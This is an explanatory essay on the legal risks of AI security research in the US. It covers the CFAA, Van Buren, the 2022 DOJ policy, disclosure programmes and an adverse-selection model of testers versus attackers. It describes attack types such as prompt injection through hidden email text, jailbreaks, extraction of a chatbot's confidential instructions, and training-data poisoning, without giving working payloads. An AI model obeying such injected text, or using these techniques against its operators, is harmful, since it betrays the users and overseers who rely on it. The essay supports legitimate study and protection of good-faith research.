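# Adverse selection in AI security research when the law is unclear

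## Security research and the rules that can reach it

Security research means testing computer systems for flaws so that somebody can fix them. Academics, consultants and hobbyists do much of this work on products they did not make, often without asking first. Attackers, who look for flaws to exploit or sell, use many of the same techniques, so laws against attackers can also apply to researchers. With AI systems, a careful person often cannot tell beforehand whether a given test is lawful, and that uncertainty may deter people who want to stay within the law more than people who don't. Economists would call the result adverse selection, in which a rule that does not distinguish good participants from bad ones drives out the good ones first.

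Purpose and care separate the two groups. In its 2022 policy on hacking cases, the US Department of Justice defined good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and must use the findings mainly to make that class of system, or its users, safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner fails this test, even if they call it research. *Safe Harbor*, a guidance page from HackerOne, a company that hosts flaw-reporting programmes for other organizations, uses almost the same wording.

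### From discovery to fix

A researcher typically buys a device or opens an account, learns how the system normally behaves, and then gives it input that its designers did not plan for. If that exposes a flaw, the researcher usually follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines this as reporting to the vendor first and going public only after the vendor has had enough time to deal with the problem.

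In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the ideal sequence for reporting a flaw. The reporter writes to the vendor, which checks the report, acknowledges it quickly and says when a patch will be ready. The reporter may test the patch, the two sides swap drafts of their announcements, and both publish on an agreed day. The flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue, so anyone running the product can look it up.

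In many cases, the vendor does not reply or disputes that the flaw exists. When CERT/CC acts as go-between, it plans to publish 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if the vendor never replies, unless it negotiates another date with the reporter. Some vendors respond with legal threats. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, write that in their experience organizations with mature security programmes are less likely to threaten a lawsuit, because they understand that threats reduce later reports. Large organizations without that expertise may be more inclined to send a cease-and-desist letter.

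Organizations can invite reports of security flaws by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, which gives the rules for receiving them. A bug bounty also pays for reports. Either may include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over research that meets set conditions.

Outsiders find what developers miss, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points to the range of uses as a reason. Billions of people use general-purpose AI, many of them in settings that nobody considered during development. Outsiders also bring subject knowledge that the developer's staff lack, new perspectives, independence from the company, and large numbers.

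### Who can act against a researcher

Security researchers can face criminal or civil cases. In a criminal case the government prosecutes, and a conviction can mean a fine, prison and a criminal record. In a civil case a private party sues, usually for money or for a court order to stop. Park and Albert list eight areas of US law that can create risk for researchers, from copyright to export controls. For AI research, most of the risk comes from anti-hacking law, copy-protection law, contract law and liability for harm.

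The main federal anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and most of its offences turn on authorization, meaning permission from the system's owner. The Act generally does not cover research on one's own device, but it may cover research on somebody else's computer without permission. Federal prosecutors enforce it, and most states have their own computer-crime statutes. Private parties can also sue under the Act if they plausibly claim at least $5,000 of harm, and some courts have let them count the cost of investigating the intrusion. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *The Cyber*, a 2017 study of the law's effect on researchers, identified only one prosecution for security research as such, but reported that companies often use the civil provision to intimidate researchers into stopping. The Justice Department's 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge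 good-faith research, but it does not bind the courts or prevent companies from suing.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. According to most courts, a researcher can be liable for bypassing such a measure even if everything they then do with the software is lawful. Liability is usually civil; a criminal case requires wilful conduct for commercial advantage or private gain. Some exemptions for security research are permanent, and others come up for renewal every three years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports the office's view that prompt injection alone does not violate Section 1201.

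Contracts are the rules that researchers encounter most often, since nearly every online service has terms of service. Some software licences also prohibit reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by taking it apart), and non-disclosure agreements can restrict what a researcher may publish. The other party enforces the contract and could sue, but Park and Albert note that damages for a minor breach would typically be small and that suing individuals can hurt a company's reputation. More often the company disables the account, which it can do without going to court or proving a loss.

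Liability for harm depends more on how a test affects other people than on whether the researcher had permission. A researcher who carelessly damages a live service may have to compensate those affected, and running a real attack against live systems can also breach the CFAA. A company can sue for defamation if a published report contains a damaging factual error. Anyone harmed can sue, including people the researcher has never heard of. For a few kinds of material, good intentions do not protect the researcher. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing them as evidence may be a crime, and so may sending them to the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that few existing reporting channels warn people about this risk.

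Fraud law can apply in all these categories, and researchers tend to overlook it. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a planned study of online age checks in which participants would wear simple disguises and present various ID cards. The team had the CFAA in mind and designed the study to avoid unauthorized access. Their lawyers then identified fraud laws as an obstacle, partly because the study used government-issued identity documents. False names, fake accounts and misleading text fed to an AI model raise the same concern. Wire fraud is a federal crime, so prosecutors again enforce the law.

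A project can also end before any of these parties hears about it. Park and Albert observe that universities and other employers often prefer to avoid risk, even when the research is common practice and probably legal, and that their lawyers often know little about security research.

### What changes when the target is an AI model

The standard way to probe an AI system is red teaming, which means testing it by acting as an adversary would. Much of this consists of typing ordinary sentences into a service that anyone can rent and looking for wording that makes the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its own safety limits. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow instructions its operator did not intend. The text can be in a web page or email that an AI assistant reads while working for the victim, who never sees the attack. Anti-hacking law developed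 around stolen passwords and bypassed controls, and it is not obvious how it applies to persuasive text.

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone means harm, so a flaw may not be a bug in the usual sense. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. Security vulnerabilities are reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, open to malicious use and fixable by a specific technical change. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first and holds back publication for no more than 60 days. Behavioral flaws include flattery, manipulation and bad responses to users in mental distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance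 notice of these, since there may be no patch to wait for and early publication may help people choose a safer product.

Existing protections fit research on security flaws better than research on AI behavior. The Justice Department's definition refers to a security flaw or vulnerability, and a chatbot that flatters a delusional user is arguably neither. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne pressed the department to explain how its policy applies to AI systems. HackerOne now offers its clients a separate safe harbor for research on AI behavior. Company programmes also exclude some research. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time (models can answer the same request differently on each attempt). It excludes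 jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular types of jailbreak.

Someone who buys a router can test it at home for years, even if the manufacturer objects. Most leading AI models run on the developer's own computers, and researchers can reach them only through an account that the developer can close. Closing an account for ordinary software may only be an inconvenience, but an AI developer can end a research project on its own product this way. Researchers can avoid this risk with models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because they can run a private copy.

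Reporting is also harder. An attack that works on one model may work on others, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out, so several companies may need the same warning. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the channels existed. These findings make it harder to attribute unreported flaws to legal fear, since a flaw can also go unreported because the finder did not know where to send it.

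Fear can also change how researchers disclose flaws. Transluce's policy allows it to skip advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbor or have a record of retaliating against researchers. Such a developer might not learn of a flaw until it is made public.

### Research on AI and research with AI

The term "AI security research" covers two activities. In one, the researcher tests an AI system itself, to find out whether a chatbot leaks data or whether an agent obeys hidden instructions. The developer then both owns the system, which makes its permission matter, and controls the account the researcher uses.

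In the other case, the AI system is a tool that a tester uses to look for holes in somebody else's software or network, such as a client's website. Permission has to come from the website's owner. The AI developer has no say over that permission, but it does control whether the model will answer. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 analysis from disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, stresses that rules allowing "evaluating" a model do not help someone who uses that model to test a third party's system. It also describes how providers' filters can block testers who have their client's full permission, because a request for help with an authorized test may look just like one for help with a break-in.

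### A leak and a decision

Suppose a researcher opens an ordinary account with an AI assistant that reads its users' email, to test whether hidden text in a message can steer it. She asks for a summary of her inbox and gets a paragraph about a stranger's biopsy. The model may have made it up. She would have to repeat the request to find out, and to show the company that the problem recurs. But she now suspects that the data belongs to somebody else, and the Justice Department's policy directs prosecutors to focus on people who knowingly go beyond their authorized access into areas such as other users' emails. The terms she accepted may also forbid the test altogether. A useful report would disclose exactly what she typed, and would probably carry her name. The company might thank her, pay her, close her account or have a lawyer write to her. If she deletes the transcript instead, she will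 probably hear nothing more about it, but any leak will remain unfixed.

A similar discovery in December 2024 ended well. According to TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (2025), Sandeep Hodkasia, the founder of a security testing firm, noticed that Meta's chatbot gave each prompt a number when a user edited it. When Hodkasia changed the number, Meta's servers sent back another person's prompt and the AI's answer. Hodkasia reported the bug privately on December 26. Meta fixed it on January 24, found no sign that anyone had abused it, and paid Hodkasia $10,000. The flaw was in the servers around the model, and security teams have long known how to handle bugs of that kind. But Hodkasia proved the flaw by requesting a stranger's data, which a less welcoming company could have treated as an offence.

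## How unclear rules could drive out researchers but not attackers

When someone requests a stranger's data from a chatbot's servers, as Hodkasia did at Meta, the company's logs may look the same whether that person plans to report the flaw or exploit it. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a guide from disclose.io, describes this as a problem for both system owners and law enforcement. One response is a broad rule that covers everyone. The argument that such a rule drives out researchers but not attackers draws on the economics of used cars.

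### Good cars and lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) offers an explanation for why nearly new cars sell for so much less than new ones. An owner learns from driving a car whether it is good or a lemon, but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars withdraw too.

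In Akerlof's model, the whole market can disappear. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, owners will sell only cars of quality below 1. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Nobody will buy at any other price p either, because the cars on offer are worth at most 0.75p to buyers. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest sales that never take place.

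In security research, the company is in the position of Akerlof's buyer, because only the person probing its system knows what they mean to do with a flaw. The company's rule works like the single price because it exposes everybody to the same penalty. A tester with little to gain gives up, and the flaws that nobody reports correspond to Akerlof's lost sales. HackerOne (2026) made a version of this claim when it launched its safe harbor for AI research, saying that legal ambiguity can slow responsible testing and increase risk. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the programmes that such a safe harbor supports.

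### Fear of a legal mistake

Akerlof's model does not cover the legal half of the argument. The usual starting point for that half is *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), which gave the standard account of chilling effects, where people give up lawful or useful activity for fear of legal trouble. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) summarizes the theory that people hold back because they fear punishment, cannot be sure how the legal system will treat them, and would have to pay for a defence. Even somebody who is confident that an act is lawful has to allow for a court getting it wrong, so a clearer statute would remove only some of a researcher's fear.

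Uncertainty can also make people less careful. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a 1985 working paper by Calfee and Craswell, models a person who chooses how much risk, x, to impose on others without knowing where a court will set the limit. The person gains B(x), others can expect to lose L(x), and F(x) is the chance that the court's limit is lower than x. If a liable person pays for the whole loss, the expected payoff is B(x) − F(x)L(x). Calfee and Craswell's 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, covers the same subject.

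Legal uncertainty has two opposite effects. A person may escape liability, which weakens the incentive to be careful. But taking less risk also reduces the chance of having to pay anything, which encourages excess caution. At the level of risk that is best for society, x\*, people are too cautious if F′(x\*)L(x\*) is greater than [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*), where the primes mark rates of change.

People are more likely to be overcautious when even a slight breach could make them liable for a large sum, as when a tester who strays just outside a permission has to pay for a company's entire investigation. If the tester had to pay only for the extra harm done by exceeding the permission, the model predicts too little caution and never too much. Calfee and Craswell show that people can be overcautious even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Risk aversion makes people more overcautious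 still.

### One hundred testers and twenty attackers

That model suits choices of degree, such as how many prompts to run or how much evidence to collect. Reporting a flaw is closer to a yes-or-no choice, so simpler arithmetic will do. Suppose a tester gains $5,000 by reporting, counting any bounty and professional credit, and loses $100,000 if the company sues. If the tester believes the chance of a lawsuit is p, the expected gain is $5,000 − $100,000 × p, which is positive only when p is below 5%.

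Suppose there are 100 such testers and 20 attackers. If the rules are clear and everyone puts the risk at 2%, all the testers report. If the rules are unclear and the testers' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, the half who put the risk above 5% quit. The attackers' acts are plainly illegal either way, so all 20 carry on.

| Situation | Testers who report | Attackers who carry on | Attackers' share |
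|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, lenient rules (everyone believes 2%) | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Unclear rules (beliefs from 0 to 10%) | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Unclear rules, and ten attackers also quit | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Unclear rules, and testers are risk-averse (they quit above 2.5%) | 25 | 20 | 44% |
| Clear, strict rules (everyone believes 8%) | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The rise from 17% to 29% reflects 50 missing reports, not more attackers. Those missing reports do harm because a flaw that nobody reports may stay open for an attacker to find. They represent at most 50 missed flaws, and possibly fewer, because testers often find the same ones. If two testers had found each flaw and decided independently whether to report it, there would be 50 flaws in total. Both testers would quit in only a quarter of cases, leaving about 12 flaws unreported. A commentary in Lawfare argues that hesitation also does harm,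 because defenders lose time and malicious actors keep working while a researcher consults a lawyer.

Clarifying the law helps only if the clear rule is lenient. Under the clear, strict rule in the last row of the table, every tester quits, twice as many as under the unclear rules. The law review article *Probabilistic Compliance* finds that less uncertainty tends to produce more compliance, but complying with a ban on testing means not testing. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Corporations can plan around a strict rule, but independent testers may be unable to because the rule could prohibit all their work.

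The result also depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss. Doubling the gain to $10,000 raises the break-even risk to 10%, at which point nobody quits. Insurance or free legal help that halved the loss would have the same effect without any change in the law.

If ten attackers quit along with the 50 testers, the attackers' share goes back to 10 in 60, or 17%, and there is no adverse selection. The share rises only when a larger fraction of testers than of attackers quits. Society would still lose the 50 reports, but it would also have ten fewer attackers. Kaplow (2011) models this trade-off in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, where making violations easier to prove deters more harm but also discourages more people from useful activity. A broad rule could do more good than harm if each attacker does enough damage.

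### What has to be true

Legal risk falls more heavily on testers than on attackers only if testers identify themselves and attackers hide. Most testers do identify themselves. *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of researchers and journalists, found that 74% of the researchers said they put their names on their reports. Gizmodo quoted the Center for Democracy & Technology's finding that nearly every documented case of researchers being treated badly involved disclosure. A researcher quoted in *Above the Parapets*, a disclose.io article, said, "Researchers publish their results; bad actors don't." The argument applies less to the researchers who publish anonymously or report through intermediaries.

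For unclear rules to drive out testers but not attackers, testers must also have more to lose relative to what they gain. An attacker who goes to prison suffers more than a tester who loses a lawsuit, but the chance of getting caught matters as well as the penalty. Suppose an attacker expects $50,000 from a flaw and would count a prison sentence as a loss of $500,000. With a 2% chance of capture, the expected loss is only $10,000, so the attack is still worthwhile. A tester who signs a report is easy to find and gets a much smaller reward, because most of the benefit of a fix goes to users who will never hear of the tester.

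The rules must also be unclear about what testers do but not about what attackers do. Contract terms come close to meeting this condition. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes interviews in which one participant pointed out that real adversaries won't stop just because the terms of service forbid something. Criminal law fits the condition less well. Extortion is plainly illegal, but an attacker may begin with the same probing as a tester, and it may be equally unclear whether that probing is lawful. If prosecutors use a broad law to stop attackers at this stage, narrowing it could help attackers as well as testers. *Accepted Practices* also raises the problem of how governments can support researchers without giving malicious actors a defence.

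Sceptics can also deny that people weigh legal risks in this way. Penney reviews decades of research on deterrence and finds little evidence that they do. People rarely know the relevant law and often don't weigh the risks against the benefits, and one review of many studies put the effects of deterrence at "modest to negligible". If that is true of both testers and attackers, unclear rules deter neither group much. The argument therefore holds only if researchers are unusually aware of the law. Some are, especially those who consult lawyers, as the team planning the study of online age checks did.

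Penney still considers chilling effects real. In an earlier study, Penney tracked views of 47 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Monthly views dropped suddenly by about 694,000, or 25%, in June 2013, when the press began reporting Edward Snowden's leaks about US government surveillance. Comparison groups of articles showed no similar drop. Reading the articles was legal, and the press reported no arrests for it, so fear of punishment does not explain the change well. Penney argues that people in uncertain situations tend to conform to what they think others find acceptable. A researcher might then drop a project because colleagues consider it improper, without estimating the chance of a lawsuit. Attackers presumably care less about those colleagues' opinions.

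### Where the comparison with used cars is loose

Akerlof's market can collapse because each departure lowers the price and causes further departures. In the example of the 100 testers, half quit, but their leaving doesn't cause others to quit. A company that noticed that a larger share of probes were hostile might tighten its rules and drive out more testers, but this doesn't follow from the argument.

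When researchers leave, the flaws they found but never reported can also still cause harm, whereas a good car kept off the market does none. Pisaniello and colleagues report that some researchers hold collections of undisclosed flaws that other people may try to steal or buy.

Most importantly, Akerlof's buyers treat good and bad cars alike because they can't tell them apart, whereas a company may know that a report is honest and threaten the researcher anyway to avoid embarrassment. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says that some AI developers are reluctant to support outside testing because they fear exposing flaws in their products, and that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. This is closer to Gresham's law, under which bad money drives out good when both must be accepted at the same value. Akerlof called that analogy "instructive, but not complete",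 because people can presumably tell good money from bad. Better evidence that a researcher is honest would not help much if the company already knows it.

### Three kinds of remedy

Akerlof noted that markets develop ways to deal with uncertain quality, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. Remedies for security research are similarly meant to distinguish testers from attackers, by judging conduct, checking identity or letting testers signal good faith.

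A rule based on conduct protects anyone who behaves as a careful researcher would. The Justice Department's 2022 policy works this way, as do safe harbors that treat good-faith research as authorized. Rapid7 (2021), a security company, proposed a defence against some civil claims under the CFAA. To use it, a researcher would have to minimize damage and try to tell the computer's owner about any flaw, and could not exploit the flaw commercially before disclosing it. Those conditions burden an attacker far more than a tester, because a flaw loses much of its value to an attacker once the owner can fix it. Rapid7 conceded that the result was complex. Words like "minimize" also leave room for dispute, so a tester may still worry about falling just short. Kat Sommer of the security firm NCC Group nevertheless told CyberScoop that governments are shifting toward regulating conduct rather than actors.

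Checking identity works more like a licence. A company verifies who somebody is, or selects researchers for a special programme, and then allows them to do things it blocks for others. This can settle whether a test is allowed before it begins. It also excludes capable people who lack the right credentials, and may let a company choose its own critics. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, proposed protecting clearly defined good-faith research instead of relying on access programmes whose members the companies choose. In the worked example, suppose a check removed the legal risk for 60 of the 100 testers and left the other 40 as uncertain as before. All 60 would report, along with half of the other 40, for a total of 80.

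Testers can signal good faith by registering a test plan under their own names or by building a record of responsible reports. Neither signal helps much if attackers can easily copy it, and newcomers have no record to show. Registering also means giving up any protection from being anonymous, which makes it easier for a company to sue the tester unless it has promised not to.

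## US anti-hacking law, from Van Buren to prompt injection

Congress passed the first federal computer-crime law in 1984, after a series of well-publicized break-ins. Existing laws on theft and trespass did not fit an intruder who copied data and left the owner's copy in place. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) followed in 1986. Its central offence covers people who obtain information by deliberately accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they were allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court examined that offence almost word by word in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

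An outsider, such as someone who logs in with a stolen password, accesses a computer "without authorization". A person "exceeds authorized access" by using a computer with permission and then getting information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The offence once covered only certain financial information, but now covers any information on any computer connected to the internet. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison.

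### When breaking a website's rules looked like a crime

If breaking a website's terms of service ends a user's right to see what the site shows them, every breach could be a federal crime. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) counted four federal appeals courts that read the Act broadly, usually treating a breach of an agreement or policy as a violation, and three that required the user to get past a technical barrier. The same security test could therefore be a crime in states under the broad reading, such as Texas and Massachusetts, but lawful in states under the narrow one, such as New York and California.

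In 2011, federal prosecutors used the Act against Aaron Swartz, an internet activist who systematically downloaded academic journal articles in breach of private computer-use policies. Swartz took his own life in 2013, two days after prosecutors rejected a counter-offer in plea negotiations. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) notes that many people saw the charges as an expansive use of the law. Swartz was not testing anyone's security, but researchers who routinely broke terms of service could see that prosecutors were willing to base a case on a private policy.

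The Justice Department gave researchers only weak reassurance that they would not be prosecuted. Its 2014 charging policy advised that prosecution "may not be warranted" when someone had only breached terms of service. *Sandvig v. Barr* concerned academics who planned to study consumer websites in ways that broke the sites' terms. In testimony, the department indicated that it could prosecute such breaches even when the harm was trivial. The trial court found in 2020 that the planned research would not be a crime, but few researchers can get a ruling before they start work.

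### A licence plate for $5,000

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia. In an FBI sting, a local man named Andrew Albo offered him about $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate, supposedly to check that she was not an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, although he knew that department policy allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

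The Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three in June 2021. Everyone agreed that he was allowed to use the database and look up licence plates. The dispute was about the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that it covered any explicit limit on the circumstances of a search, including its purpose. On that view, an employee could lawfully open a file to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it again to help write a job application to a competitor. The majority held that "so" refers only to the method just described in the statute, namely using a computer one has permission to use. Taking information from a folder that is closed to the employee is therefore an offence, but the reason for opening a permitted folder doesn't matter.

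The Court applied what it called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" to both phrases, asking whether a person can enter a computer system at all and whether they can enter a particular area within it. It found support in the Act's rules on civil suits, which define damage and loss in terms of technological harm such as corrupted files. It also observed that the government's reading would criminalize sending personal email from work or using a pseudonym on Facebook.

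*Van Buren* settled that a bad purpose does not turn permitted access into a crime, but a footnote left open whether only technical limits count as gates or whether a contract or policy can also close an area. Suppose an AI company accidentally leaves its internal logs open to every account, and its terms forbid customers to open them for any reason. A researcher who opens the logs commits no offence under this provision if only technical limits count, but she may commit one if contracts count too.

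### The case for a broader law

In dissent, Justice Thomas, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, argued that the majority had ignored how permission normally works. A valet may drive a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. A neighbour with permission to draw water for himself trespasses if he draws it for somebody else. They thought the same rule should apply to computers, so Van Buren had no right to look up the record without a police reason.

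The gates test also produces awkward results. An employee who deletes every file minutes before resigning commits no offence if he was ever allowed to delete them, but one who plays solitaire does if his employer has banned all access to the games folder. Thomas doubted that a broader reading would criminalize ordinary behaviour, since the Act requires intent and most violations are misdemeanours. The majority replied that an intent requirement doesn't protect people who knowingly break their employer's rules by checking sports scores at work.

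The dissent's argument has some force for AI services because attackers can buy accounts too, and a rule that disregards purpose protects anyone with a valid login. The ruling reassured security researchers, but it also overturned the conviction of Van Buren, who believed he was selling confidential police data to a man who wanted to unmask an undercover officer. Clearer gates help a careful tester know what she may access, but an attacker who stays on the same side of them gets the same protection. Siva Kumar and colleagues answer that victims still have other remedies, such as suing for breach of contract under state law.

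### The 2022 charging policy

The U.S. Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a May 2022 policy in the manual that federal prosecutors follow, makes a defendant's purpose relevant again, this time to protect researchers. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant both carried out and intended good-faith security research. They must also consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any charge under the Act.

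The policy partly resolves the question in the Court's footnote. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant knew the facts that put an area off limits. They may not bring a case solely because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the general public. This includes services that let people register without human intervention, as most consumer chatbots do.

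The department keeps an exception for contracts that completely prohibit access to particular files or accounts, although Crowell & Moring argue that this may conflict with the reasoning in *Van Buren*. The department also treats a clear cease-and-desist letter as ending authorization once the recipient understands it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, took a similar view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Mondaq, it held that a platform could revoke a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company. If a researcher carries on after an AI company sends her a cease-and-desist letter, a disagreement over terms can therefore become a possible CFAA violation.

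The policy's definition of good faith requires access "solely" for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told SC Media that this word makes it unclear whether the policy covers researchers who also want payment or recognition. Most researchers want at least one of these. Crocker also pointed out that a later administration could rescind the policy. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and a defendant can't enforce it even in a federal prosecution because, under its final paragraph, it creates no rights.

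It is unclear how much the policy changed. When the Department of Justice announced it, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department "has never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research". Insurance Journal (2022) called worries about misuse of the Act "largely theoretical", but reported that critics could point to numerous cases they considered misuse. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), insist that the risk is real and that prosecutors have targeted good-faith researchers. But one of the cases they cite, that of Swartz, concerned journal articles rather than security research. If prosecutions of researchers were always rare, the policy mainly reduced an exaggerated fear, which could still bring some cautious researchers back.

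The department does not appear to have announced a repeal or revision since 2022. It has moved the original announcement to an archive whose pages carry a warning that they may be outdated. On December 3, 2026, it issued a nine-page memo on AI, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes the memo as guidance for companies on their own use of the technology.

### Eight attacks on a machine-learning system

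Before *Van Buren*, Siva Kumar and colleagues analysed eight kinds of attack on a machine-learning service. For attacks made through queries, they assumed a legitimate paying user whose contract resembled Google's terms for developers. They compared the broad and narrow readings of the offence of obtaining information. They then considered a separate offence of knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer, which a person can commit with or without an account.

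| Attack | Obtaining information, broad reading | Obtaining information, narrow reading | Causing damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input so that the model misjudges it | No | No | No |
| Recovering sensitive features the model uses | Possible | No | No |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Possible | No | No |
| Copying the model by questioning it | Possible | No | No |
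| Making the model do a task it was not built for | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contaminating the training data | Possible | No | Yes |
| Tampering with a model as others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting ordinary bugs in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow reading clears five attacks that would or might have been crimes under the broad one, although two of them, repurposing a model and contaminating its training data, could still be crimes because of the damage they do. In practice, the narrow reading helps with the other three. These include testing whether a model trained on hospital records reveals who was a patient, which someone has to do for the hospital to learn of the leak.

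Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading, and thought that security would benefit. They applied the adverse selection argument to terms of service, which they expected to deter researchers but not sophisticated attackers. They did not measure how either group behaves. They also suggested that companies unable to rely on their terms would have more reason to build better technical defences.

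### Can a sentence open a gate?

In 2020, the typical attack on a model used doctored images or large numbers of queries. Attackers now also use prompt injection against chatbots, often in plain English, and legal scholars disagree about whether it counts as hacking.

The fullest argument that prompt injection violates US anti-hacking law comes from *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) by Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas. Kilovaty reasons that an AI service contains code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, so a user who deliberately gets past that code has gone through a closed gate. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters commands into a website that make its database reveal or change restricted records. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, considers SQL injection illegal, and Kilovaty sees a strong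 case for treating prompt injection the same way. On this account, it makes little difference whether the system had stored the information or generated it on the spot.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, take the opposite view. They call it "a stretch" to describe prompting a model past a refusal as hacking, because the user doesn't bypass a real code restriction or fake a password. The user only asks a question that the model will answer, though its maker would prefer it didn't. They say the same about a user who retrains a downloadable model to remove its safeguards, since the developer has already handed over the whole model. Lemley had represented technology companies that filed a brief supporting Van Buren.

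Albert and colleagues support legal protection, but they partly agree with Kilovaty. They think there is a "reasonable case" that prompt injection violates the Act, even when the tester acts in good faith, though they consider the question unsettled. They find it hard to say what the "areas" of a language model are, because the Court had files, folders and databases in mind. A prompt that draws out private training data might cross from one area to another if the model is separate from the box where the user types, but not if the two form a single area.

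Part of the disagreement may come from treating all AI restrictions alike. Albert and colleagues describe a system in which one filter screens the user's prompt, another screens the answer, and the company's hidden instructions sit in between. Those filters somewhat resemble gates, but much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from training, and its answer can change with the wording of a request. Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and Kilovaty concedes that the distinction is hard to apply to AI. Kilovaty also suggests that the law might have to consider the user's intent and how dangerous the output is. Kilovaty's later article, *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), proposes ways to limit prosecution to harmful and dangerous injections.

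### One direct and one indirect injection

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account words a request so that a chatbot prints its confidential instructions. This is a direct injection because she types it herself. Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two readings. Under one, drawn from passages that treat access as entering a part of the computer, she has done nothing illegal because she only used the text box that came with her account. They compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret.

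Other passages refer to obtaining information from areas that are "off limits". If the hidden instructions are such an area, she may have committed the offence. Her motives are no defence, because courts ask whether she meant to get access, not whether she meant harm. She has probably not committed the damage offence on either reading, since courts generally hold that revealing information does not damage a computer.

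Federal prosecutors should decline her case under the 2022 policy if they accept that she acted in good faith. If they don't, the model's first refusal could help them prove that she knew she was going too far, because the policy lets even a failed technical barrier count as evidence of knowledge. The company could still try to sue if it can show a large enough loss.

If she instead gets the chatbot to write something it is supposed to refuse, Kilovaty would still say that she had obtained information. The "off limits" reading fits this case less well, because *Van Buren* refers to information "located in particular areas of the computer", and the model's answer was not stored anywhere before she asked.

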